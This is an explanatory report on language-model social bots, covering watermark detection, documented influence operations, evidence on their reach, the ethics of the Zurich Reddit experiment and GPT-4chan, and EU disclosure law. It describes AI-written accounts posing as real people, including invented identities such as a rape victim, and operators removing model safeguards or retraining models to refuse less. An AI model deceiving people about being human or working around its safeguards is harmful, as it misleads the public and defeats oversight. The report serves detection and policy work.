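Companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to text as their models generate it. In one design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step and makes tokens from one half more likely. Someone with the key can count how many of a text's tokens come from the favoured half.

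Without a watermark, about half of the tokens in a post should be favoured ones. If the watermark raises this to 70 per cent, a post of 35 tokens would contain about 24.5 favoured tokens instead of 17.5. That is 2.4 standard deviations above chance, which could still be a coincidence on a platform with millions of posts. Twenty such posts would contain 490 instead of 350, which is more than 10 standard deviations above chance. Pooling posts works especially well here because, in a well-designed scheme, people's writing habits are unrelated to the secret key.

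The software has to add the watermark when it generates the text, and Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that an adversary may not allow this. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Most of this research describes bots that start from open-weight models, so watermarks can't be relied on to expose them.

Watermarks could still help platforms recognise accounts that use a company's own service, like the ChatGPT botnet. They could also help when a customer fine-tunes a model that the company continues to run, as with the version of GPT-4o that Dawkins and colleagues trained, because the company still controls how the text is generated. A platform would need access to the key or to a checking service for each company's watermark. Finding no watermark would not show that a person wrote the posts, so a platform that needs to know would have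 to look for other evidence, such as an identity check.

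## Have such bots been used on real platforms, and did they change anything?

Operators have run language-model bots on real platforms since at least 2023, but no publicly known bot has been trained with SFT on users' posts and then with DPO. Most operators prompted an existing model, and a few used a modified open-weight one. Investigators have usually found that the bots' posts reached few real people. The posts' effect on people's opinions is mostly unknown because hardly anyone has measured it.

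### From ChatGPT to downloaded models

The best-documented early case is fox8, a ChatGPT botnet that Yang and Menczer found in 2023 because some of its accounts had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. Its unidentified operators had the accounts reply to and retweet one another, which made the network detectable. The best text classifiers of the time could not tell the accounts from human ones. Yang and Menczer described how the network behaved but did not establish whether anyone bought the cryptocurrency it promoted.

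In *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub described 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The researchers could not establish who ran the accounts. The network first used OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Llama 3 that other developers had retrained to refuse fewer requests. A company can cut off operators who use its model if it notices them, and the model may refuse some of their requests. Running an open-weight model on their own computers avoids both problems.

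That retraining was a form of SFT on conversations with an assistant rather than on tweets. It makes the refusals that exposed fox8 less likely but doesn't teach the model to write like X's users, so the bots probably kept much of an assistant's style.

The security company Recorded Future found a similar switch in CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news websites. In 2024 it reported that CopyCop was using OpenAI's models to rewrite real articles with a political slant. Some published articles still contained the model's notes about the slant it had been told to adopt. By September 2025 the network had grown to more than 300 websites and was using modified versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. According to Recorded Future, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, runs the network with support from Russian military intelligence. CopyCop is related to social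 bots but isn't an example of them, because it mainly publishes articles.

Leaked documents suggest that at least one company, the Chinese technology firm GoLaxy, wanted to make closer use of people's posts. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained the internal files, which describe mining social media profiles and using DeepSeek's open-weight model to create personas, apparently for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mining profiles could mean collecting data to train a model, but could equally mean choosing targets or writing prompts.

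### Agents on Chinese open-weight models

In September 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation into influence campaigns run by agents, programs that use a language model to operate other software and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to a summary in *The Jerusalem Post* (2026), US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. Between them, they used Chinese open-weight models to run thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on such models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

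The Iranian network posed as American citizens, according to *The New Bot Army* (Walla, 2026), a report in Hebrew. *Particularly Disturbing and Dangerous* (Adelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, adds that the operators had removed the models' safeguards. Because the models ran on private equipment, no AI company could cut the operators off. Neither report mentions training the models on users' posts.

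One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, IntelEye used DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts that posted about the coming Israeli elections, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. The company denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the newspaper that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to improve detection.

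Posting on both sides is consistent with a technical test, but an operator who wanted to inflame an argument might do the same, so the purpose of the accounts remains unclear. Sellek also said that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement and were not very successful. He had a reason to play down their influence, and The Jerusalem Post gives no view or reply counts to check his claim against. Israelinfo (2026), a Russian-language news site, also quotes a description of these first agent-run attempts as "still crude".

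Sources disagree about how common such campaigns are. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that they will probably spread, and that agents can both work at scale and blend in with human users. But Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026), a contractor's study of Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X, found no widespread use of agents to create new accounts. The accounts' posting fell by half over 2024–2026, and their number stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The contractor thinks the operators are probably using AI to write better posts instead of more of them, which counting posts would not detect.

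### Campaigns that prompted a company's model

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, covers networks Meta removed mainly in the first half of that year. Every covert influence network in the report used generative AI in some identifiable way, though some used it only for a profile photo. A year earlier, Meta had regarded AI-written content as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups.

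The clearest example of social bots in the report is a for-hire network from Israel with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It ran pages that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts commented on the pages' posts to make them look popular. The network's software automatically called an AI platform to generate comments that responded to the content of each post. Meta found the network while investigating suspected activity in the region. Meta does not name the firm behind the network or say whether it was one of the two in the newspaper's investigation.

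Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. Two of them included large numbers of fake accounts:

- Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation had about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 further X accounts that commented on the stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and its politics varied with the apparent customer. Signs of coordination appeared when several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.
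- The other was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site. Anthropic's own monitoring found the account that was building it, and the company linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul.

Across these cases, operators asked Claude to make its text sound natural and to remove signs of machine writing. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic also collected posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style. Fine-tuning on users' posts has the same aims, but these operators pursued them through prompts.

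OpenAI reported two further cases in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes them. A Russian group ran a false research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The group used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but the employees seem to have written much of the centre's research. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and the emails offering them to editors, and to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

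A bot farm on X is the hardest case to interpret. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that only about 200 of them were posting on the political subject X highlighted, the effect of American data centres on electricity bills. X did not say what the others were doing, how many people had seen the posts, or whether a language model wrote them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had described a separate covert campaign against American data centres. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in English and Chinese. The shared subject doesn't show that the same people ran both.

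### What is known about the models

| Case | Scale | Model | How the operators used or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 Twitter accounts | ChatGPT | Prompted |
| Network found by Clemson, 2024 | 686 X accounts | OpenAI's models, then Llama 3 | Prompted, then a version retrained to refuse less |
| CopyCop, 2025 | Over 300 websites | Llama 3 | Modified to refuse less |
| IntelEye, 2026 | About 1,000 accounts | DeepSeek | Ran it as agents |
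| Israeli network removed by Meta, 2026 | 1,259 accounts | Unnamed AI platform | Prompted automatically |
| LKM network, 2025 | About 70 websites and 320 X accounts | Claude | Prompted |
| Malaysian platform, 2026 | About 1,000 X accounts | Claude | Prompted, also to build software |
| Iranian journalists, 2025–26 | Seven invented people | ChatGPT | Prompted |
| Accounts removed by X, 2026 | About 200,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

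None of these cases shows a bot trained with SFT on a platform's posts, with or without DPO afterwards. Some of the bots used Llama 3, which Meta had trained with both SFT and DPO before releasing it, but that training taught the model to be a good assistant, which is nearly the opposite of what EvoBot was trained to do.

The nearest known case is a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, not an influence operation. A model fine-tuned on a forum's persuasive comments wrote some of the replies, though the researchers reported no DPO stage.

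The lack of known cases is limited evidence that trained bots haven't been used, because investigators can miss them. Anthropic and OpenAI discover misuse of their own services, most of which is bound to be prompting. Someone who trains a downloaded model doesn't appear in their records. Platforms can see posts and account behaviour, but neither reveals how the operator made the model. The models behind fox8 and CopyCop became known partly because their operators published text that revealed them, and a well-trained bot would produce such text less often.

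Operators may also have little reason to fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning makes posts sound more like those of a platform's users, but the operations in these reports failed mostly because few people saw their posts.

### How far the posts travelled

Anthropic and OpenAI rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it either appears on several platforms but stays within its original community, or spreads to new communities on only one platform. In Category Three, it appears on several platforms and spreads to new communities. In Category Four, it reaches another medium, such as newspapers or radio, and in Category Five, public figures amplify it. Category Six operations provoke a policy response, some other concrete action or a call to violence.

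The ratings below come from Anthropic and, for OpenAI's cases, from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Operation | Main channel | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LKM network | Its own websites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Iranian comments | Social media | Two |
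| Iranian articles | Real online publications | Four |
| Operation in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news | Four |
| Russian research centre | A false institution, forged documents and the press | Five |

The Iranian operation is the most useful comparison, because the same people used the same model to write both comments and articles. Their comments drew few likes, views or replies, but they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and has found that those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

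Part of this pattern is true by definition, because an operation must spread to another medium to reach Category Four. A network of social bots could be seen by a million people on several platforms and still rate no higher than Category Three. A publication's follower count also doesn't measure how many people read any one article in it. The raw figures for the Iranian comments are therefore better evidence that the bots failed than their rating is.

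Meta gives follower counts and advertising costs, which allow another comparison. One Russian network used AI to produce photos, videos, biographies and research articles for the staff of an invented think tank. It spent about $6,400 on advertising, and its pages and Instagram accounts gained about 400 followers, or $16 per follower. A network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russian clients, spent $21,400 and had about 189,600 followers, or 11 cents per follower. Its pages posed as local brands and built an audience with patriotic material before introducing politics. Both networks used AI, so something else must explain the difference, plausibly knowledge of the audience. The comparison is crude because the networks may have bought advertising for other reasons, and some followers may be fake.

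Fake engagement can inflate all such figures. The Israeli network used automated comments to make its main accounts look popular. Those Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many were people who saw the posts rather than other bots. The Malaysian platform's software recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the platform was built partly to produce artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify the numbers.

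The record also contains only operations that someone caught. Meta concludes that detection based on behaviour, technical traces and networks of accounts still works against AI-enabled operations, and it found all the networks in its report this way. The report can't show how often these methods fail, because a network that escaped them would not be in it. Meta expects that defenders will probably not keep their advantage indefinitely.

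### The case for doubting a large effect

A post must reach people to influence them, but they can read it without changing their minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The best reason to doubt that such bots changed much is that influence operations were never short of text. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations at OpenAI, made this argument in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. AI helps operators write more and translate better, but they still need a credible way to put the result in front of people. Two years later, OpenAI's most striking observation about its Russian and Iranian cases was that they closely resembled operations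 from before AI. On this account, training a bot to sound more human improves text that was already good enough and doesn't help it reach people.

Research on earlier, human-run accounts supports the doubts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with data on what appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 presidential election, when Russia's Internet Research Agency was running fake accounts on a large scale. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the agency's posts, and most of that exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

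That study could still have missed a small effect, and small effects are hard to find by any method. Suppose a campaign moves a candidate's support by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of δ between two opinion polls, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each poll needs about

n = 2 · p(1 − p) · (2.8 / δ)²

respondents, where p is the level of support. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.002, n is 980,000. Even then, the polls could not show whether the bots or something else that happened that week had caused the change. The absence of a measured effect on any election is therefore what one would expect whether the bots had no influence or a little.

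### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), argues that past campaigns are a poor guide to future ones. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write and adapting to people's reactions. Menczer, who helped to uncover fox8, is a co-author.

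Their central concern is false consensus. People judge what is normal or acceptable partly by what others seem to think, so a swarm could influence them without winning any argument. Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal and 40 of them support it. If 25 bots add supportive comments, visible support rises from 40 to 52 per cent, and a minority view looks like the majority's. This could happen even if each comment were short, unoriginal and unpersuasive on its own. Testing whether single posts change minds would miss this effect, as would counting likes.

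Fine-tuning would also matter most here. Readers might become suspicious of 25 comments in the same assistant's style, but if the comments varied as people's do, they would look like separate opinions. The swarm would still have to repeat its message, and the experiments with Telegram channels suggest that software can detect such repetition in a loud campaign but often misses it in a quiet one.

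Cheap agents also let an operator afford many failed campaigns. If each campaign has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Nimmo doubted that AI solves the problem of distribution, but he gave a similar warning that operations can fail for years and then "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

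The argument's weakness is that it combines abilities researchers have mostly demonstrated separately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models can persuade people in long conversations. Fine-tuned models can write posts that readers fail to recognise as machine-written, and the campaigns of September 2026 suggest that agents can run fake accounts with little human help. No public case yet shows these abilities working together on a large audience. As of August, Meta had not seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, and the accounts exposed a month later were reportedly crude.

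The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if bots could reach a real audience, which most of the operations in these reports failed to do. A swarm might earn real followers by taking part in a community for months, and the 2016 data can't show what effect it would then have. The doubters have the better evidence about the bots that investigators have exposed. Those bots mostly talked to one another or to nobody, and the operations that did reach the public relied on radio stations, editors and employees.

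Better evidence would have to come from the platforms, which know who saw each post before they removed it. They could compare the later behaviour of those users with that of similar users who happened not to see the post. Outside researchers usually lack this information, and the Zurich team instead put its own bots into real discussions without telling the participants.

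## Is it defensible to build and publish such bots for research?

Most of the criticism of the Zurich team was about its decision to post to people who hadn't been told they were reading a bot's comments. Researchers in this field also decide whether to train on people's posts, whether to build a bot, and whether to release it. A good reason for one of these decisions often doesn't justify another. For example, someone developing a detector may need a convincing bot to test it on without needing to publish the bot or open an account for it.

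### Training on people's posts

Almost nobody whose posts end up in a training set has agreed to that use. Researchers usually justify this by saying that the posts are public and that they can't ask a million users. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), for example, uses archived discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Its ethics statement says the work needed no approval from an ethics board because the data are public and the researchers recruited no participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a 2021 review found that only 13.9 per cent of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned ethics review.

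People who post publicly accept that strangers will read their posts, but they don't necessarily accept every other use. The same article describes a paper, based on Reddit posts, that its researchers retracted after complaints even though they had ethical approval. The lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress the paper had caused the community.

Fine-tuning makes the problem harder because SFT makes the model more likely to generate each training post, and it may later reproduce parts of one. A study that counts words keeps nothing of any one post. The difference matters most when the writer has deleted the post, since deleting it from a platform doesn't remove it from datasets that researchers have already downloaded. Researchers can check which posts still exist before they train, but they can't account for posts deleted afterwards. The only dependable way to remove a post's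 influence is to retrain the model without it, and even then, anyone who downloaded the old version still has it.

Kong and colleagues removed links, phone numbers and email addresses from the tweets they used for EvoBot and masked user names, which prevents the most direct kind of identification. However, their template for account summaries has fields for name, location, profile description, creation date and past posts, and the summaries are useful because they keep what is distinctive about a user. A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom one in 200 lives in a certain city, one in 100 is a nurse and one in 50 supports a certain football club. If these traits are independent, about one user has all three.

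The paper also quotes six tweets from one account word for word, with most of the letters in the account's name masked. If a search engine can find those tweets, readers can still identify the account.

Identifying a person matters more when a model writes in their place. Another example in the paper is a post about Covid booster vaccines that EvoBot wrote for what appears to be the same account. The post is harmless, and the paper doesn't say whether the dataset had labelled this account as a person or a bot. But a reader who traced the account could attribute an invented opinion about vaccines to its owner. BluePrint avoids most of this risk by averaging users into groups. This makes a model worse at imitating any one person, which matters for some simulations but probably not for training a detector.

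### Two ethics statements

EvoBot's paper and the one by Dawkins and colleagues both include an ethics statement, and the two are quite different.

Dawkins and colleagues accept that malicious actors could use their finding that fine-tuned models are hard to detect. But they think it more likely that such people are "already doing so", since tutorials on fine-tuning are easy to find. They also argue that researchers too often test detectors on "straw man" problems that don't resemble how people use language models.

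The second argument is better. Researchers had to build a fine-tuned model to find out that detectors which were almost perfect on unmodified models did little better than guessing on fine-tuned ones. A platform that trusted the earlier tests would have been badly misled about how well it could detect such bots.

There is less evidence that people are "already doing so". Tutorials show that people could fine-tune a bot, but no publicly known influence operation has trained one on a platform's posts. Still, Dawkins and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning cost them less than $30 per model, so their paper can't have removed much of an obstacle for anyone with moderate skills. It may matter more to people who would not otherwise have tried, because such a paper shows them that the method works without their having to test it.

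Dawkins and colleagues also consider the harm that detectors can do, which EvoBot's statement does not. They note that AI helps people write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others. They therefore recommend looking for machine-written text only with a particular harm in mind, such as astroturfing.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse EvoBot for disinformation. They say they have strict review procedures to ensure that the model is used only for research, but they don't describe these procedures, and the paper's abstract links to public code. They leave watermarking, real-time filtering and auditing to future work. The broader impact section also lists "social media management" among the applications EvoBot could improve, which is hard to reconcile with a restriction to research.

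Safeguards added after the code is released don't apply to copies people have already downloaded. Adding the watermark before release might not have helped much either, because anyone running the code could remove it. The main choice for Kong and colleagues was therefore whether to publish the generator at all.

There is a serious case for publishing EvoBot's code. The paper's tables contain inconsistencies that outsiders can probably resolve only by rerunning the experiments. The model is also small and old, and a capable group could write similar code from the paper's description. But working code is most helpful to people who couldn't have written it themselves, rather than to well-resourced influence operations.

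The benefits may also last longer for attackers than for defenders. EvoBot's detector learned from posts by Llama 2 and did poorly on unfamiliar datasets, so its value will fall as operators move to newer models. The method of ranking posts with a detector doesn't depend on Llama 2, so an attacker can repeat it with a new model and detector. Some findings still have lasting value for defence. For example, platforms that know single posts are unreliable evidence can focus on accounts and campaigns, whichever model operators use next.

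### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is known for racist and antisemitic abuse, and other researchers had already published an archive of more than 130 million of its posts. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan. He used supervised fine-tuning without preference optimisation.

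Kilcher then let the model post on the same board without telling its users. Over a few days, his bots wrote more than 30,000 posts. Users became suspicious, partly because so many posts came from one unlikely country, and argued about whether the source was a bot, a team of people or a government. Some kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had stopped.

He also published the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it more than a thousand times before the company blocked access. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University condemned the deployment in an open letter that hundreds of researchers signed. They accepted that someone could have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, for example to study or detect it, but found no such justification for deploying the bot. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who researches medical AI, objected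 that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher called it a prank and argued that a few more offensive posts made no difference on a board already full of them.

That may be true of the average post, but it is a poor defence of the deployment, which had no research question that could justify even a small harm. Kilcher's most interesting claim was that GPT-4chan scored higher than the original GPT-J on a truthfulness benchmark, and that result would have been the same if the bot had never posted.

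### The University of Zurich experiment

The Zurich team wanted to know whether findings on AI persuasion hold in ordinary discussions, since most studies use paid participants who know they are being observed. On r/ChangeMyView, users can award a "delta" to replies they find convincing, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team's accounts replied to posts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that a language model wrote the replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes randomly assigning posts to three conditions. In each condition, the software generated 16 candidate replies to a post and another model chose one. For the personalised replies, a model first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.

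| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Models also given the inferred personal details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The fine-tuned model was the least persuasive of the three. If the groups were about equal in size, its difference from the first row is only just statistically significant. The other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, so the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

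The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The team replied to 1,061 posts but discarded those whose writers later deleted them, leaving 478. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta and each condition had lost the same share, the rates would fall to roughly 8, 8 and 4 per cent, and the fine-tuned model's lead over people could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives different, later counts of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 per cent, perhaps because it includes follow-up comments and posts that the summary left out.

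The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that 43 per cent of these comments contained a claim to an identity and 65 per cent an appeal to personal experience. The team said that its members had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, so they either approved the invented identities and experiences or failed to notice them.

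The archive doesn't show which model wrote which comment. Nobody outside the team can use it to check the result for the fine-tuned model.

#### Reactions and outcome

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but at first defended the study, arguing that disclosure would have made it unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In a magazine report archived by the AI Incident Database, Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, called the study the worst violation of internet research ethics she had seen. She and others also feared that the scandal would make conventional research on AI's influence harder. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the harm to the forum, which works only if people trust that they are arguing with other people.

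It is still unclear who was responsible. In its summary, the team says the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to the university, the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The university also told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. Yet the university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

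That commission initially declined to stop publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the canton's data protection commissioner raised concerns about the profiling of users. The researchers then issued a full apology, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments.

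The researchers reported that no user ever said they suspected AI had written the comments, and they took this as a hint that botnets could blend in. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both can be true, since Reddit has access to far more than the text of the comments. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether readers can detect bots than about whether platforms can.

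The best argument for the experiment is weaker than it seems. The argument is that only a covert test shows what covert campaigns could achieve, because their operators won't ask for consent either. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that taking part in a study is a service to others, so people must know about its risks even when these are low. Low risk may justify a lighter review, but it doesn't mean that someone has volunteered. The users had invited arguments against their views, which is some defence of sending them arguments, but not of profiling them or inventing a rape victim for them to talk to.

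### Other ways to find out

Some deception may be unavoidable in research on persuasion. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that people behave differently when they know a study is about misinformation. Researchers can describe the study as one about news consumption and explain its real purpose afterwards, but participants should know from the start that they are in a study.

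A forum experiment could work similarly. Moderators could recruit members who agree that software may write some of the replies they receive over the next few months, without learning which ones. These volunteers would probably be warier than other users and might differ from them in other ways. But they would be equally wary of human and software replies, so the comparison between the two would still be fair. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they gladly help researchers who ask first. They might have refused this request, but the team could then have tried a forum set up for the purpose.

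Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in nearly 77,000 consenting participants, which shows how much researchers can learn with consent. Dawkins and colleagues tested whether readers recognise fine-tuned posts, with approval from an ethics board and participants who knew that some of the tweets came from AI. Neither design can show how people react when they suspect nothing, which is the one thing the Zurich method was better placed to measure.

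Testing bots on archived discussions involves no new contact with anyone. OpenAI, for example, tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, an approach the moderators contrasted favourably with the Zurich study. But someone still has to judge the replies, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* warns against using models in place of human readers without careful checks, having found systematic differences between models and people in what changes their minds. Closed simulations deceive nobody, but they can differ too much from a real platform to test a detector fairly, as the simulated Telegram channels did.

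The usual compromise is to release a bot in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Other researchers released a replica before the largest version came out, so staging delayed public access but could not prevent it. Staging would probably work less well for a fine-tuned bot, which is much cheaper to copy. Giving the model only to researchers with a stated purpose would restrict access for longer, but it would exclude people without the right institutional backing.

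Publishing a detector carries a risk even if the generator stays private. EvoBot's training needed a detector to rank posts, and anyone who can query a published detector freely can use it the same way. To reduce this risk, a platform could run the detector privately, or a research group could limit who queries it and how often.

Sharing generated posts may be the best option for detection research. In Dawkins and colleagues' tests, posts by other fine-tuned models were better examples for recognising posts by fine-tuned GPT-4o than posts by unmodified GPT-4o were, so defenders can benefit from such posts without having the model that generated them. The researchers offer a dataset of this kind to others, but some of its posts paraphrase real tweets, so a group that follows their example still has to consider the people who wrote the originals.

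## What do law and platform rules require?

Since August 2026, EU law has required disclosure for most bots that could be used for astroturfing. US law requires it only in narrow cases. Platform rules go further than either, but an operator who breaks them usually loses only the accounts.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use, and deployers, who use one. A company can be both. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of the transparency rules, three of which matter for social bots:

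| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated text in a form that software can read and detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

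The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed only the marking duty for existing systems, so all three duties now apply in full.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered by Article 50(1). The rule applies to two-way exchanges, including those the bot starts, so it clearly covers a bot that argues with people in replies. It is less clear whether it covers one that only publishes posts. People must get the notice by their first interaction with the bot, and a hidden watermark or a line in the terms of use is not enough.

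Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is already obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A bot trained to write like a platform's users could hardly qualify, especially if the training works well.

The marking duty exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter a text. The guidelines treat translation as exempt, but not paraphrasing that changes a text's style and meaning. An influence operation could therefore translate human-written posts without marking them. Providers also need to do only what is technically feasible, and a watermark is hard to detect reliably in one short post.

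Article 50(4) covers opinions as well as facts, on subjects such as politics, public services and health. A reply of "LOL" would need no label, but a short argument for a policy probably would. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking. The guidelines also say that the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation should be public, so an operator can't meet that condition and stay covert.

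#### Who is exempt?

The AI Act excludes systems that researchers develop and use only for science. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the Zurich team's might therefore be exempt from the duty to disclose, but it would still have to comply with data protection law and research ethics.

An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50. A company that releases only a model has no duties under the article, because a model is just one component of a system. Someone who retrains an existing system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of a new one.

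Private individuals have no deployer duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. Conventus Law reported that a draft of the guidelines would have denied this exemption to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy decisions. The final version omits that example and lists individuals' personal sharing of deepfakes on social media as exempt. The change makes it easier for an unpaid activist with a few bots to claim the exemption, although the provider's duties would remain.

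The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. When the European Commission approved the English text in July, it said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

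### What large platforms must do about bots

A platform that only hosts other people's posts has no duties under Article 50, but it does have some under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The strictest DSA duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

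Article 34 of the DSA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The article, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, also requires them to consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find.

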